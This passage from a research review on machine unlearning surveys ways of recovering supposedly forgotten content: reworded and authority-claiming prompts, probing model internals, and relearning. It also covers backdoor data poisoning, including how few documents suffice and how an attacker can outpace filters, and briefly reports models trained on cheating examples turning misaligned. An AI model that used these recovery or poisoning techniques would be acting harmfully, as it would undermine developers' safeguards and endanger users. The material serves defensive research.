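| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high |
| RMU | About 4 times as high |
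| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as high |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models fell into the same two clusters as in the separation measurements. For weight divergence regularisation, the differences were within the margin of error. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as that method in every model, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers. The model with 20% SGTM also did as well under RMU as the most disentangled ones, which doesn't fit the trend.

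Wybitul and colleagues also measured the damage to articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the unlearning methods never used. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. The damage from RMU showed no clear order on these articles, perhaps because the effects were too small to measure.

They caution that SGTM may have changed properties of the models other than entanglement. One candidate is where the knowledge is stored, since knowledge concentrated in a few parameters might be easier to edit even if it were just as entangled. Still, the experiment rules out differences in data or method as the explanation, and together with the earlier indirect evidence it makes a good case that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. The finding has little practical use, though, because a developer who had used SGTM could delete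 the reserved parameters instead.

### Protecting adjacent examples separately

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the damage without changing how the model was trained. They divide the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote examples, which are not. Their method has two stages.

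First, it raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote examples at its original value, automatically adjusting the strength of this constraint. It ignores the adjacent examples at this stage because their gradients would conflict with the forgetting.

The second stage repairs the model's performance on the adjacent examples. The program computes the gradient that would improve it, then subtracts the parts that point along the gradients of the forget and remote losses. A small step in the remaining direction improves performance on the adjacent examples and leaves the other two losses almost unchanged. In the two-parameter example, subtracting the forget part leaves an update that changes only w₂, which is the repair in the last column of the table. Subtracting the remote part too would leave no update at all, but a network with millions of parameters has many more directions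 available.

Keeping the average forget loss steady turned out not to be enough. Suppose two forget examples each have a loss of 3 after the first stage. The second stage could move them to 0 and 6, which keeps the average at 3 but lets the model get the first one right again. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the losses before and after, pair them up, and penalise

W₂² = average of (old loss − new loss)²

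which is 9 in this case. Without the penalty, an image classifier again recognised 18.9% of the training pictures it was supposed to forget. With it, the figure was zero.

That classifier sorts pictures into 20 broad groups, one of which is fish. The researchers made it forget aquarium fish, with the four other kinds of fish as the adjacent set. Its accuracy on new pictures was:

| Method | Aquarium fish (forget) | Other fish (adjacent) | Everything else (remote) |
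|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

SalUn and DELETE are earlier unlearning methods. After DELETE, the classifier could barely recognise any fish. But its average accuracy on retained pictures fell only from about 85% to 79%, because the four adjacent kinds of fish are a small part of the 99 classes that remain. A developer who reported only the average would have missed the problem.

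The two-stage method worked less well on harder tasks. On photographs of faces, it reduced accuracy on the forget set from 81.4% to 25.5%, but also reduced accuracy on the adjacent set from 89.9% to 75.1%. In a text experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to treat toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to undo this without affecting its accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people. The share of toxic sentences classified as normal fell from 78.1% to 14.3%, while accuracy on the harmless ones fell from 95.5% to 85.9%.

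In all these tests, success means the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. Cheng and colleagues chose this goal deliberately, but it differs from matching the retraining baseline, because a classifier retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish. The tests covered only classifiers, not models that generate text.

The method requires labels that mark each example as unwanted, adjacent or remote. The datasets in the image experiments came with those labels, but a web corpus has none, and someone who can't list all the unwanted documents can't reliably list the harmless ones adjacent to them. If an unwanted document ends up in the adjacent set by mistake, the second stage will restore what the first stage removed.

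*What Should LLMs Forget* avoids hand labelling by giving more protection to retained examples that are close to the forget set in the model's representations. This makes sense when the forget set is complete, as in TOFU. When it isn't, the retained examples closest to it may be unwanted documents that nobody found. For the vet, the nearest neighbours of her 40 listed pages could well be the 10 unlisted pages about her, and the edit would then give extra protection to her address.

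## How much supposedly forgotten content can be recovered

The benchmarks described above mostly use one fixed question format. Somebody who wanted the vet's address could reword a failed question or keep the conversation going, and with a copy of the model they could also inspect its internal activity or train it further. Researchers have tried all of these methods on edited models and have often recovered much of the content.

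The implications of a test result for a developer depend on the access to the model that the test assumes. Anyone can reword a question, but further training requires either the model's parameters, which developers of open models publish, or a fine-tuning service.

### Asking in other words

*Cascade* (2026) describes a typical test, which poses each of 400 questions about TOFU's invented authors in five ways: in the original words, in a paraphrase, indirectly, with a partial clue, and as an explicit demand for the information. The correct answer is the same for all five, so differences in the results come from the wording. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten facts by using alternative names or by chaining questions so that the model had to work out one fact to reach another.

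In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for wording that recovers supposedly forgotten content. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these work only through the prompt, and their scores on TOFU's standard test fell almost to zero when the model had to forget 20 authors. The other four change the model itself, and the team attacked these using 40 questions about two authors. One language model wrote the hostile questions and revised those that failed. Another scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

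| Method | Score on the standard forgetting test | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. Microsoft Research publicised the study in November under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

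A score of 0.999 is the p-value from TOFU's comparison of answer probabilities, not the proportion of content removed. A model can pass that comparison and still write out the right answer when asked.

The wording of the questions made a large difference. Questions that claimed special authority produced leaks in 82.5% to 90% of cases, and multiple-choice questions in 45% to 70%. Models edited with RMU leaked in 95% of cases when they had to complete a text, about 20 percentage points more than models edited with the other methods. The answers that leaked most under one method were often not those that leaked most under another, so a developer can't rely on tests of someone else's edit.

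Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 cases. Gupta and colleagues counted these leaks differently, by how many words the answer shared with the reference. There were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, perhaps partly because words are hard to match across scripts.

The study probably overstates how much the models retained. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the automatic verdict was right for seven, and two of the three errors were false alarms. In one false alarm, the model gave the occupations of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, and the judge still scored the answer 0.739. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen TOFU might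 give the same answer, but the study reports no leak rate for such a model. Guessing can't explain every correct answer, because one edited model reproduced almost word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style.

There is less evidence on longer conversations. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people extracted hazardous information from an RMU model with hand-crafted attacks over several turns, although the model had resisted many automated attacks.

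These leaks may occur because the edit merely taught the model to refuse. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tried to check this by switching off the internal direction associated with refusal. The experiment worked properly on only one edited model, a variant of RMU, where it brought back no measurable knowledge of hazardous biology. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. So at least that edit did something other than add a refusal.

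Content can also return without an attack. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its parameters with fewer digits. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 finding that compression to four bits per parameter restored a substantial part of what unlearning had hidden. Developers should therefore test the compressed version that people will use.

### Looking inside the model

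In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of 23 models edited by various methods to forget hacking knowledge. *Anthropic Exposes AI's Fake Forgetting* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that some of them scored close to 25% on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, about the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the edit.

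The researchers found two main kinds of hiding. In the first, text about cybersecurity triggers the edit, which scrambles the model's internal calculation. These edits did best on the ordinary test. In the second, which includes gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before the edit put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. With two other methods, cancelling a single direction in the model's activity raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

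*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that, with almost all the unlearning methods, a decoder recovered more sensitive content from the model's hidden layers than appeared in its answers. The decoder is a separate model trained to turn internal activity into text, so the finding is convincing only if the decoder recovers much less from a model that never saw the content.

Failing to find information in a model doesn't prove that it was removed. Deeb and Roger note that simple probes find little of the targeted information in the activations of models unlearned with RMU, yet other methods have extracted it.

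### Relearning and its control

Suppose a tester trains an edited model on the staff pages of other practices, which don't contain the vet's address. If the model then gives out her address, the edit must have left it there, unless the model could guess it. The same result after training on the vet's own staff page would show nothing about the edit, because any model would learn the address from that page.

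Many published tests don't clearly distinguish these two cases. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add so much new information to the model that they may re-teach what they are supposed to detect. They also found that test results vary greatly from task to task.

Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate the cases. They start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original parameters and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer only if

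I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model from which someone had fully removed the date should look no different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it. They collect facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model forget them all. Then they retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and ask about the rest. Their measure is

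recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. This held when the loss of accuracy on retained questions was limited to 5%. In one experiment, RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

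When the researchers instead tested random birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so successful unlearning there may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from the original training.

#### What to subtract

Those rates below 35% may mean that almost nothing was left. Guessing scores 25% on four options, and Deeb and Roger found that a model which had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% after the same retraining. A fairer measure would subtract this control:

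share retained = (edited − control) / (original − control)

with all three accuracies measured after the same retraining. Suppose the original model scores 90% and the control 31%:

| Edited model's accuracy after retraining | Recovery rate | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 83% |
| 32% | 36% | 2% |

The right control is the retraining baseline, because it differs from the edited model only in never having been trained on the forget set. It shows how much of the apparent recovery comes from guessing, practice with the test format and content learned from the relearning text. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) used this control with image classifiers. Editing had reduced the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. Further training on retained pictures alone brought it back to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures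 stayed at 50% after the same treatment. The edited classifiers had therefore clearly kept information about the forgotten pictures.

The baseline rarely exists for hazardous knowledge in a large language model. The filtered models described earlier are the closest thing to it, and they resisted fine-tuning far longer than edited models did.

### Loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, that fine-tuning on harmless public text can restore supposedly forgotten content. They made Zephyr-7B forget WMDP's hazardous material, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that these contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 rated the model's written answers from 1 to 10. In one set of runs, unlearning with NPO reduced the average rating from 5.92 to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08.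 When gradient ascent was used instead, the average fell to 1.67 and rose to 5.2 after relearning.

Part of that rise may come from the model writing fluently again. The kind of answer they quote from an edited model is mostly broken words, so it gets a low rating whatever the model still encodes, and almost any fine-tuning on clear prose could raise that rating. Their tests with exact answers avoid this problem. In one, a model that had forgotten the Harry Potter books named Hermione Granger again after training on excerpts that never mentioned her. In another, general facts about the main characters led a model to repeat passages from one of the novels.

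Recovery worked in more than 70% of cases after a light edit, but became harder the longer the edit ran. With RMU, relearning restored the ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported that brief training on unrelated examples could also undo unlearning, and that they recovered most of the supposedly removed abilities with several such methods.

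#### Why it comes back

Hu and colleagues used lists of first names to study how forgotten content returns. They had a model memorise lists in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then edited it until it never produced the pair. When they trained it again on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", it began to add "Mark" again. The edit had made each name less likely but had not removed the link between them. After the longest relearning, the model produced the pair every time if it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

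This suggests that text on a related subject should work best, and relearning experiments with *BLUR* supported this. But those experiments allowed more training steps for larger sets of relearning text, as Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

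They then tested the effects of subject and sentence structure separately. After making a model forget ten TOFU authors, they tried to recover the authors' full names with two sets of questions. The first asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording. The second set restored the forgotten names far more reliably. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, it restored them within a few updates, while the first set never did.

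The format of the answers may explain this. Each consists of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is", followed by a name. Unlearning lowers the probability of every token in the answer, but Yoon and colleagues found that it suppressed the stock phrase much more than the name. Training on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name.

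This explanation is persuasive for TOFU, which GPT-4 wrote in a uniform style, but it fits the filler text less well. The filler and the Harry Potter text scored about equally low on the researchers' own measure of structural similarity to the forgotten answers. That edit may have been so shallow that almost any training reversed it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the wording. A model's internal representations vary a lot along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. They found that existing edits leave the minor components almost unchanged and mostly change the dominant ones, where relearning easily reverses the edits. Changes to minor components are harder to reverse. The two explanations may overlap, since a phrase that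 recurs in hundreds of answers probably affects the dominant components most.

### Edits designed to last

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the edit could no longer succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the new set, relearning brought back none of the names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which reduced the side effects. Its average score on the authors it should remember was 0.31, which is still poor but higher than the 0.16 it scored without paraphrasing. The main relearning test used questions in TOFU's original wording. A harder test would also use the new wordings, or a forget set of ordinary web pages instead of questions.

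Xiao and colleagues concentrate the edit on the minor components, which are less common directions, and report much better resistance on three datasets. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) similarly removes the directions that many texts share before calculating each update. In Llama-3.1-8B, its reduction in accuracy after an attack was 80 times that of the best earlier method for hazardous biology and 30 times for cybersecurity, while the loss on general text rose by only 0.1%. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the earlier method reduced biology accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The 80-fold ratio therefore mainly shows how little of the earlier method's effect survived the attack.

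**Sharpness-aware training.** An ordinary edit may succeed only at one precise setting of the parameters, so that a small change undoes it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) therefore replaces the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

max over |δ| ≤ ρ of L_F(θ + δ)

where δ is a small change to the parameters and ρ its maximum size. This consistently improved resistance on WMDP and MUSE, and helped against hostile prompts too. But the objective covers only changes up to ρ, and an attacker who trains for long enough can go further. The attacks also used some of the forgotten examples, so they don't cleanly separate hidden knowledge from new learning.

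*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the forget set into parts and removes them in stages. With two parts, the first stage suppresses part A while preserving part B, and the second suppresses both. An attacker who relearns B can undo the second stage, but the first should still suppress A. This made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning. By the same reasoning, an attacker who relearns A has to undo both stages and may recover B as well, so the protection depends on which part the attacker has, and the developer can't choose that.

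Siddiqui and colleagues found that edited image classifiers resisted relearning better when their parameters had moved further from the original ones. Adding a loss term that rewards this distance gave better resistance than earlier methods. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiments on language models, however, an edit of this type did far more damage than RMU.

**Distillation into a fresh model.** *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an ordinary unlearning edit, then trains a randomly initialised model to imitate the edited model's outputs. The new model copies the behaviour without inheriting the internal structure behind the forgotten ability. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers explains that this is why it relearned the ability slowly. A variant that needs less computation partly overwrites the edited model with noise,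 then repairs it by the same kind of imitation. At its strongest setting, this variant resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

That result came from small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks, and even 60% of a full training run is a lot of compute for a large model. A noised copy also shares a starting point with its teacher, which is when models pass on hidden traits most easily, so tests should look for those traits as well as the forgotten facts. The researcher suspects that no method applied after training will be both robust and efficient. In his view, lasting removal seems to require serious damage to the model, but such damage doesn't guarantee it.

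Any claim that a model resists recovery of forgotten content depends on how hard the testers tried to recover it. Deeb and Roger attacked a model whose developers had edited it to withstand fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the model from before the edit.

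## Removing poisoned examples when only some are found

Developers who discover poison in a corpus have usually found only a few of the poisoned examples, whereas researchers who test an edit on TOFU have every example about the authors that the model should forget.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The trigger hardly occurs in the rest of the corpus or in ordinary tests, so almost no clean data counteracts the behaviour and the tests rarely reveal it.

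Unlike the vet, who helps the developer find her pages, an attacker hides the poison. Deleting 40 of the vet's 50 pages probably makes the model less likely to give out her address, but deleting the same share of the poison may achieve nothing. But nobody minds if the developer keeps the poisoned examples it has found, so it can use them to look for the rest.

### How much poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss and is high for text that is hard to predict. They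 counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or one token in about 620,000. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In the largest corpus, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

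A fixed number is bad news for filtering. If an attacker plants N documents and a filter has recall r, then (1 − r)N of them remain. To leave fewer than 250, the filter needs

r > 1 − 250/N

The true threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so a cautious developer would want to leave no more than 100:

| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
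|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | over 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | over 99.75% | 99.9% |

A filter for hazardous biology can miss thousands of documents and still be useful, because the model learns little from each. But an attacker can overcome a poison filter with 98% recall, which misses one poisoned document in 50, by planting 50 times as many documents as the attack would otherwise need. This may be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The attacker can also write documents designed to pass the filter. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

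When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test whether a backdoor from the original training survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The figure of 250 poisoned examples applies to one simple behaviour, and other behaviours may need more.

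### Why retraining is no longer the yardstick

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the problem of repairing a model when the developer has identified only part of the corrupted data. The forget set F is then a subset of the full corrupted set M. A model retrained without F can still learn the backdoor from the rest of M, so a model trained without any of M is a better baseline. Researchers can train one because they planted the corruption themselves, but a developer who hasn't identified all of M can't.

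They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added a few white pixels to the corner of 500 pictures and gave them all the same label, so that a classifier would assign that label to any picture with the white pixels. They then varied the share of the 500 that the developer had found. Retraining from scratch without the found pictures did not help until that share reached about 80%, because about a hundred leftover pictures were enough to plant the backdoor again.

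Retraining worked better when the researchers instead swapped the labels on half the cat and dog pictures. Each additional mislabelled picture that the developer found improved the result, so a partial list can help someone who retrains. Backdoors are harder to remove because very few examples can sustain one.

Of the methods that Goel and colleagues tried, only Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) could remove the backdoor with 10% of the poison identified. For each parameter, SSD estimates its importance to the found poison, f, and to the training set as a whole, r. If f is more than k times r, where k is a threshold, the simplest version of the method sets

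new parameter = old parameter × r/f

A parameter that is 100 times as important to the poison therefore shrinks to a hundredth of its value. SSD succeeds partly because it does no further training, so the undiscovered poison cannot restore the backdoor. That poison affects r only slightly, because r is an average over the whole training set.

SSD also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs. The researchers found that a few parameters were far more important to the backdoor than to anything else, whereas the effect of the swapped labels was spread more evenly across parameters.

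These experiments assume that the found examples are a random sample of the poison. A developer could get such a sample by carefully checking a random part of the corpus, but finding 10% of the poison this way would mean checking about 10% of the corpus, which is 26 billion tokens for the largest corpus in the gibberish experiments. In practice, developers will rely on filters and tip-offs, which tend to find the most conspicuous examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that the task gets harder as the identified share falls, and an unrepresentative sample probably makes it harder still.

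### Editing with a complete list

A complete list would make retraining work again, but quicker edits can still fail. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper they revised in January 2026, gave eight unlearning methods all of the poison. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation that the original training had needed, which is generous for an edit. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers used four kinds of poison:

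- Targeted poison made the image classifier mislabel one particular picture.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 give a wrong answer about reviews that mentioned Disney.
- Indiscriminate poison lowered the image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Gaussian poison added random noise to some training examples. It did no noticeable harm, but left a trace that the researchers could measure.

No method removed all four. Methods that worked on one model or one kind of poison often failed on another. For example, gradient ascent reduced the effects of targeted and Gaussian poison in the image classifier but reduced them much less in GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the developer had identified the poison, found that success depended on the type and setting of the attack.

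The results for indiscriminate poison show how much the methods differ. With 1,250 poisoned pictures and the full 10% budget, the classifier's accuracy on new pictures was:

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which imitates the old model on clean data and moves away from it on poison | 84.2% |
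| Further training of the last three layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10.0% |

Further training on clean data, the most successful edit here, usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. With Gaussian poison, the researchers kept a record of the noise ξ that they had added to each example. After the edit, they computed the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the original, noise-free input, and calculated

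trace = (g · ξ) / (ε|g|)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model had never seen the noise, this would average zero over many examples. In one test, the average was 0.35 in size before the edit and 0.23 after it, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership-inference test, which uses the loss on an example to guess whether the example was in the training set. An auditor who relied on that test would have wrongly concluded that they had removed the data.

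#### Why clean training misses the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples would, so a short edit doesn't have enough steps to move them back. The second is that poison moves them in a direction that clean data doesn't affect.

A simple linear model illustrates the second explanation. Let the model's output be

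w · x + vt

where x describes the ordinary features of an input, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A training step on squared error changes v by an amount proportional to

(target − output) × t

Every clean example has t = 0, so clean training never changes v. If poison has made v large, the backdoor stays. Indiscriminate poison, by contrast, causes errors on clean pictures, which clean training can correct. This may be why further training worked so well in the table.

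The researchers tested their explanations only on linear and logistic regression, where they could calculate the best parameters exactly. Deep networks probably don't separate the directions as cleanly. The German-switching backdoor did weaken during clean training, although slowly.

### Repairing a model from a few known examples

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD by making extreme importance estimates rarer, because a wrong estimate can make SSD shrink a parameter that the model needs. It also introduced a way to set the threshold k when the amount of poison is unknown.

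The threshold is hard to set because the developer has no clean data to test against. If accuracy on the remaining training data falls after an edit, that could mean the edit damaged the model, or that the model now gives undiscovered poisoned pictures their true labels, which count as errors because the attacker changed the recorded ones. Potion therefore uses only the known poison. It lowers k step by step until the model gives those pictures the attacker's label only about a fifth as often as before. It doesn't aim for zero, because some poisoned pictures really belong to the attacker's chosen class and should keep that label.

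The researchers call poison "healed" when the model gives a picture with the trigger its true label. They averaged results over CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes, CIFAR-100, with between 10% and 100% of the poison known. They also tried each method with a single known example:

| Method | Poison healed, 10–100% known | Change in ordinary accuracy | Poison healed, one example known |
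|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.2% | 0.0 points | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 points | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points | 68.0% |

In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, Potion took 11 seconds and retraining took 141. Potion also repairs the model much better than retraining does, and it can do so with one known example, although the results with one example varied a lot. A single example can be enough because every poisoned picture has the same trigger and so depends on the same parameters. If an attacker had planted several unrelated backdoors, an example of one would probably reveal little about the others. Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on larger image models, with faint wave patterns and patches that moved from corner to corner as triggers, but they did not test it on language models.

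Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, try to manage without any of the original training data. They collect or make a small set of examples with the suspected type of corruption, and briefly fine-tune the model on them to make the problem worse. If θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the parameters after this fine-tuning, the repaired model is

θ − s(θ′ − θ)

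where s sets the strength of the correction. This could suit someone who has downloaded an open model, but they need to know roughly what kind of corruption to imitate.

### Searching backwards from one bad output

Sometimes a developer has no known poisoned examples, only a clearly wrong output, such as the model labeling a stop sign as a speed limit. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one such output to search for the training examples that caused it. The method starts with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. On their own, these estimates often failed to identify the poisoned examples.

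The new method therefore measures how each training example's estimated influence changes when the affected picture and its label are altered. It makes many versions of the picture by blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours, and gives each a random label, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The estimated influence of poisoned examples then falls almost every time, while that of clean examples has no consistent pattern. The method flags any training example whose estimated influence falls sharply under nearly all the alterations, and the developer retrains the model without them.

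The researchers tested three attacks on two datasets and counted an attack as removed if it worked less than 5% of the time afterwards. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases, and the next-best methods in three. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures for the first two attacks below and roughly as many for the third, the results were:

| Attack | Poison found (recall) | Flagged pictures that were poison (precision) |
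|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 100% | 13.3% |
| Subtle changes to pictures with correct labels (Witches' Brew) | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Patch in the corner | 99.1% | 17.6% |

With the faint pattern, these rates imply that the method flagged about 3,800 pictures to catch 500, so the developer lost about 3,300 good ones. Accuracy barely fell because tens of thousands of pictures remained. But the false alarms matter more if the developer uses a quick edit instead of retraining. SCRUB and SSD removed the poison but also made the model much less accurate, because they push it away from the good pictures that were flagged. The false alarms did about as little harm when the developer trained the model further without the flagged pictures as when the developer fully retrained it.

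The Witches' Brew result shows that recall, the share of the poison found, can be a poor guide to whether deleting it will stop the attack. Deleting the 19.4% of the poison that Delta-Influence had found stopped the attack completely, while deleting only the other 80.6% left it working every time. Only a few of the poisoned pictures were causing the harm, and a search that starts from the harm can find them. With the faint pattern, however, a developer had to find nearly all of the poison to remove its effect. A developer facing an unknown attack can't tell in advance which of these cases applies.

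Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training picture instead of an affected output. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, this found only 8.4% of the poisoned pictures and didn't stop the attack. A bad output is therefore a more reliable starting point, at least for this method. But somebody has to see the bad output first, and a well-chosen trigger may never appear in ordinary use or testing. Delta-Influence also needs the whole training set and an influence estimate for every example in it, which is much easier for 50,000 pictures than for trillions of tokens.

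### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test suspicious data by training a small model on it and checking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss a backdoor that appears when the same data is mixed with clean examples.

Their main experiment was a version of the number-list experiments on subliminal learning. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

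Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either could be the cause of the trait. Training links the trait to the task because that takes a smaller change to the model. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve the task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

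They express this in a simple regression model. With n poisoned examples and m clean ones, the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but stays at about 3% if the clean data is unrelated (q = 0).

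The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with a request to cheat in the system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. An image classifier showed a similar effect.

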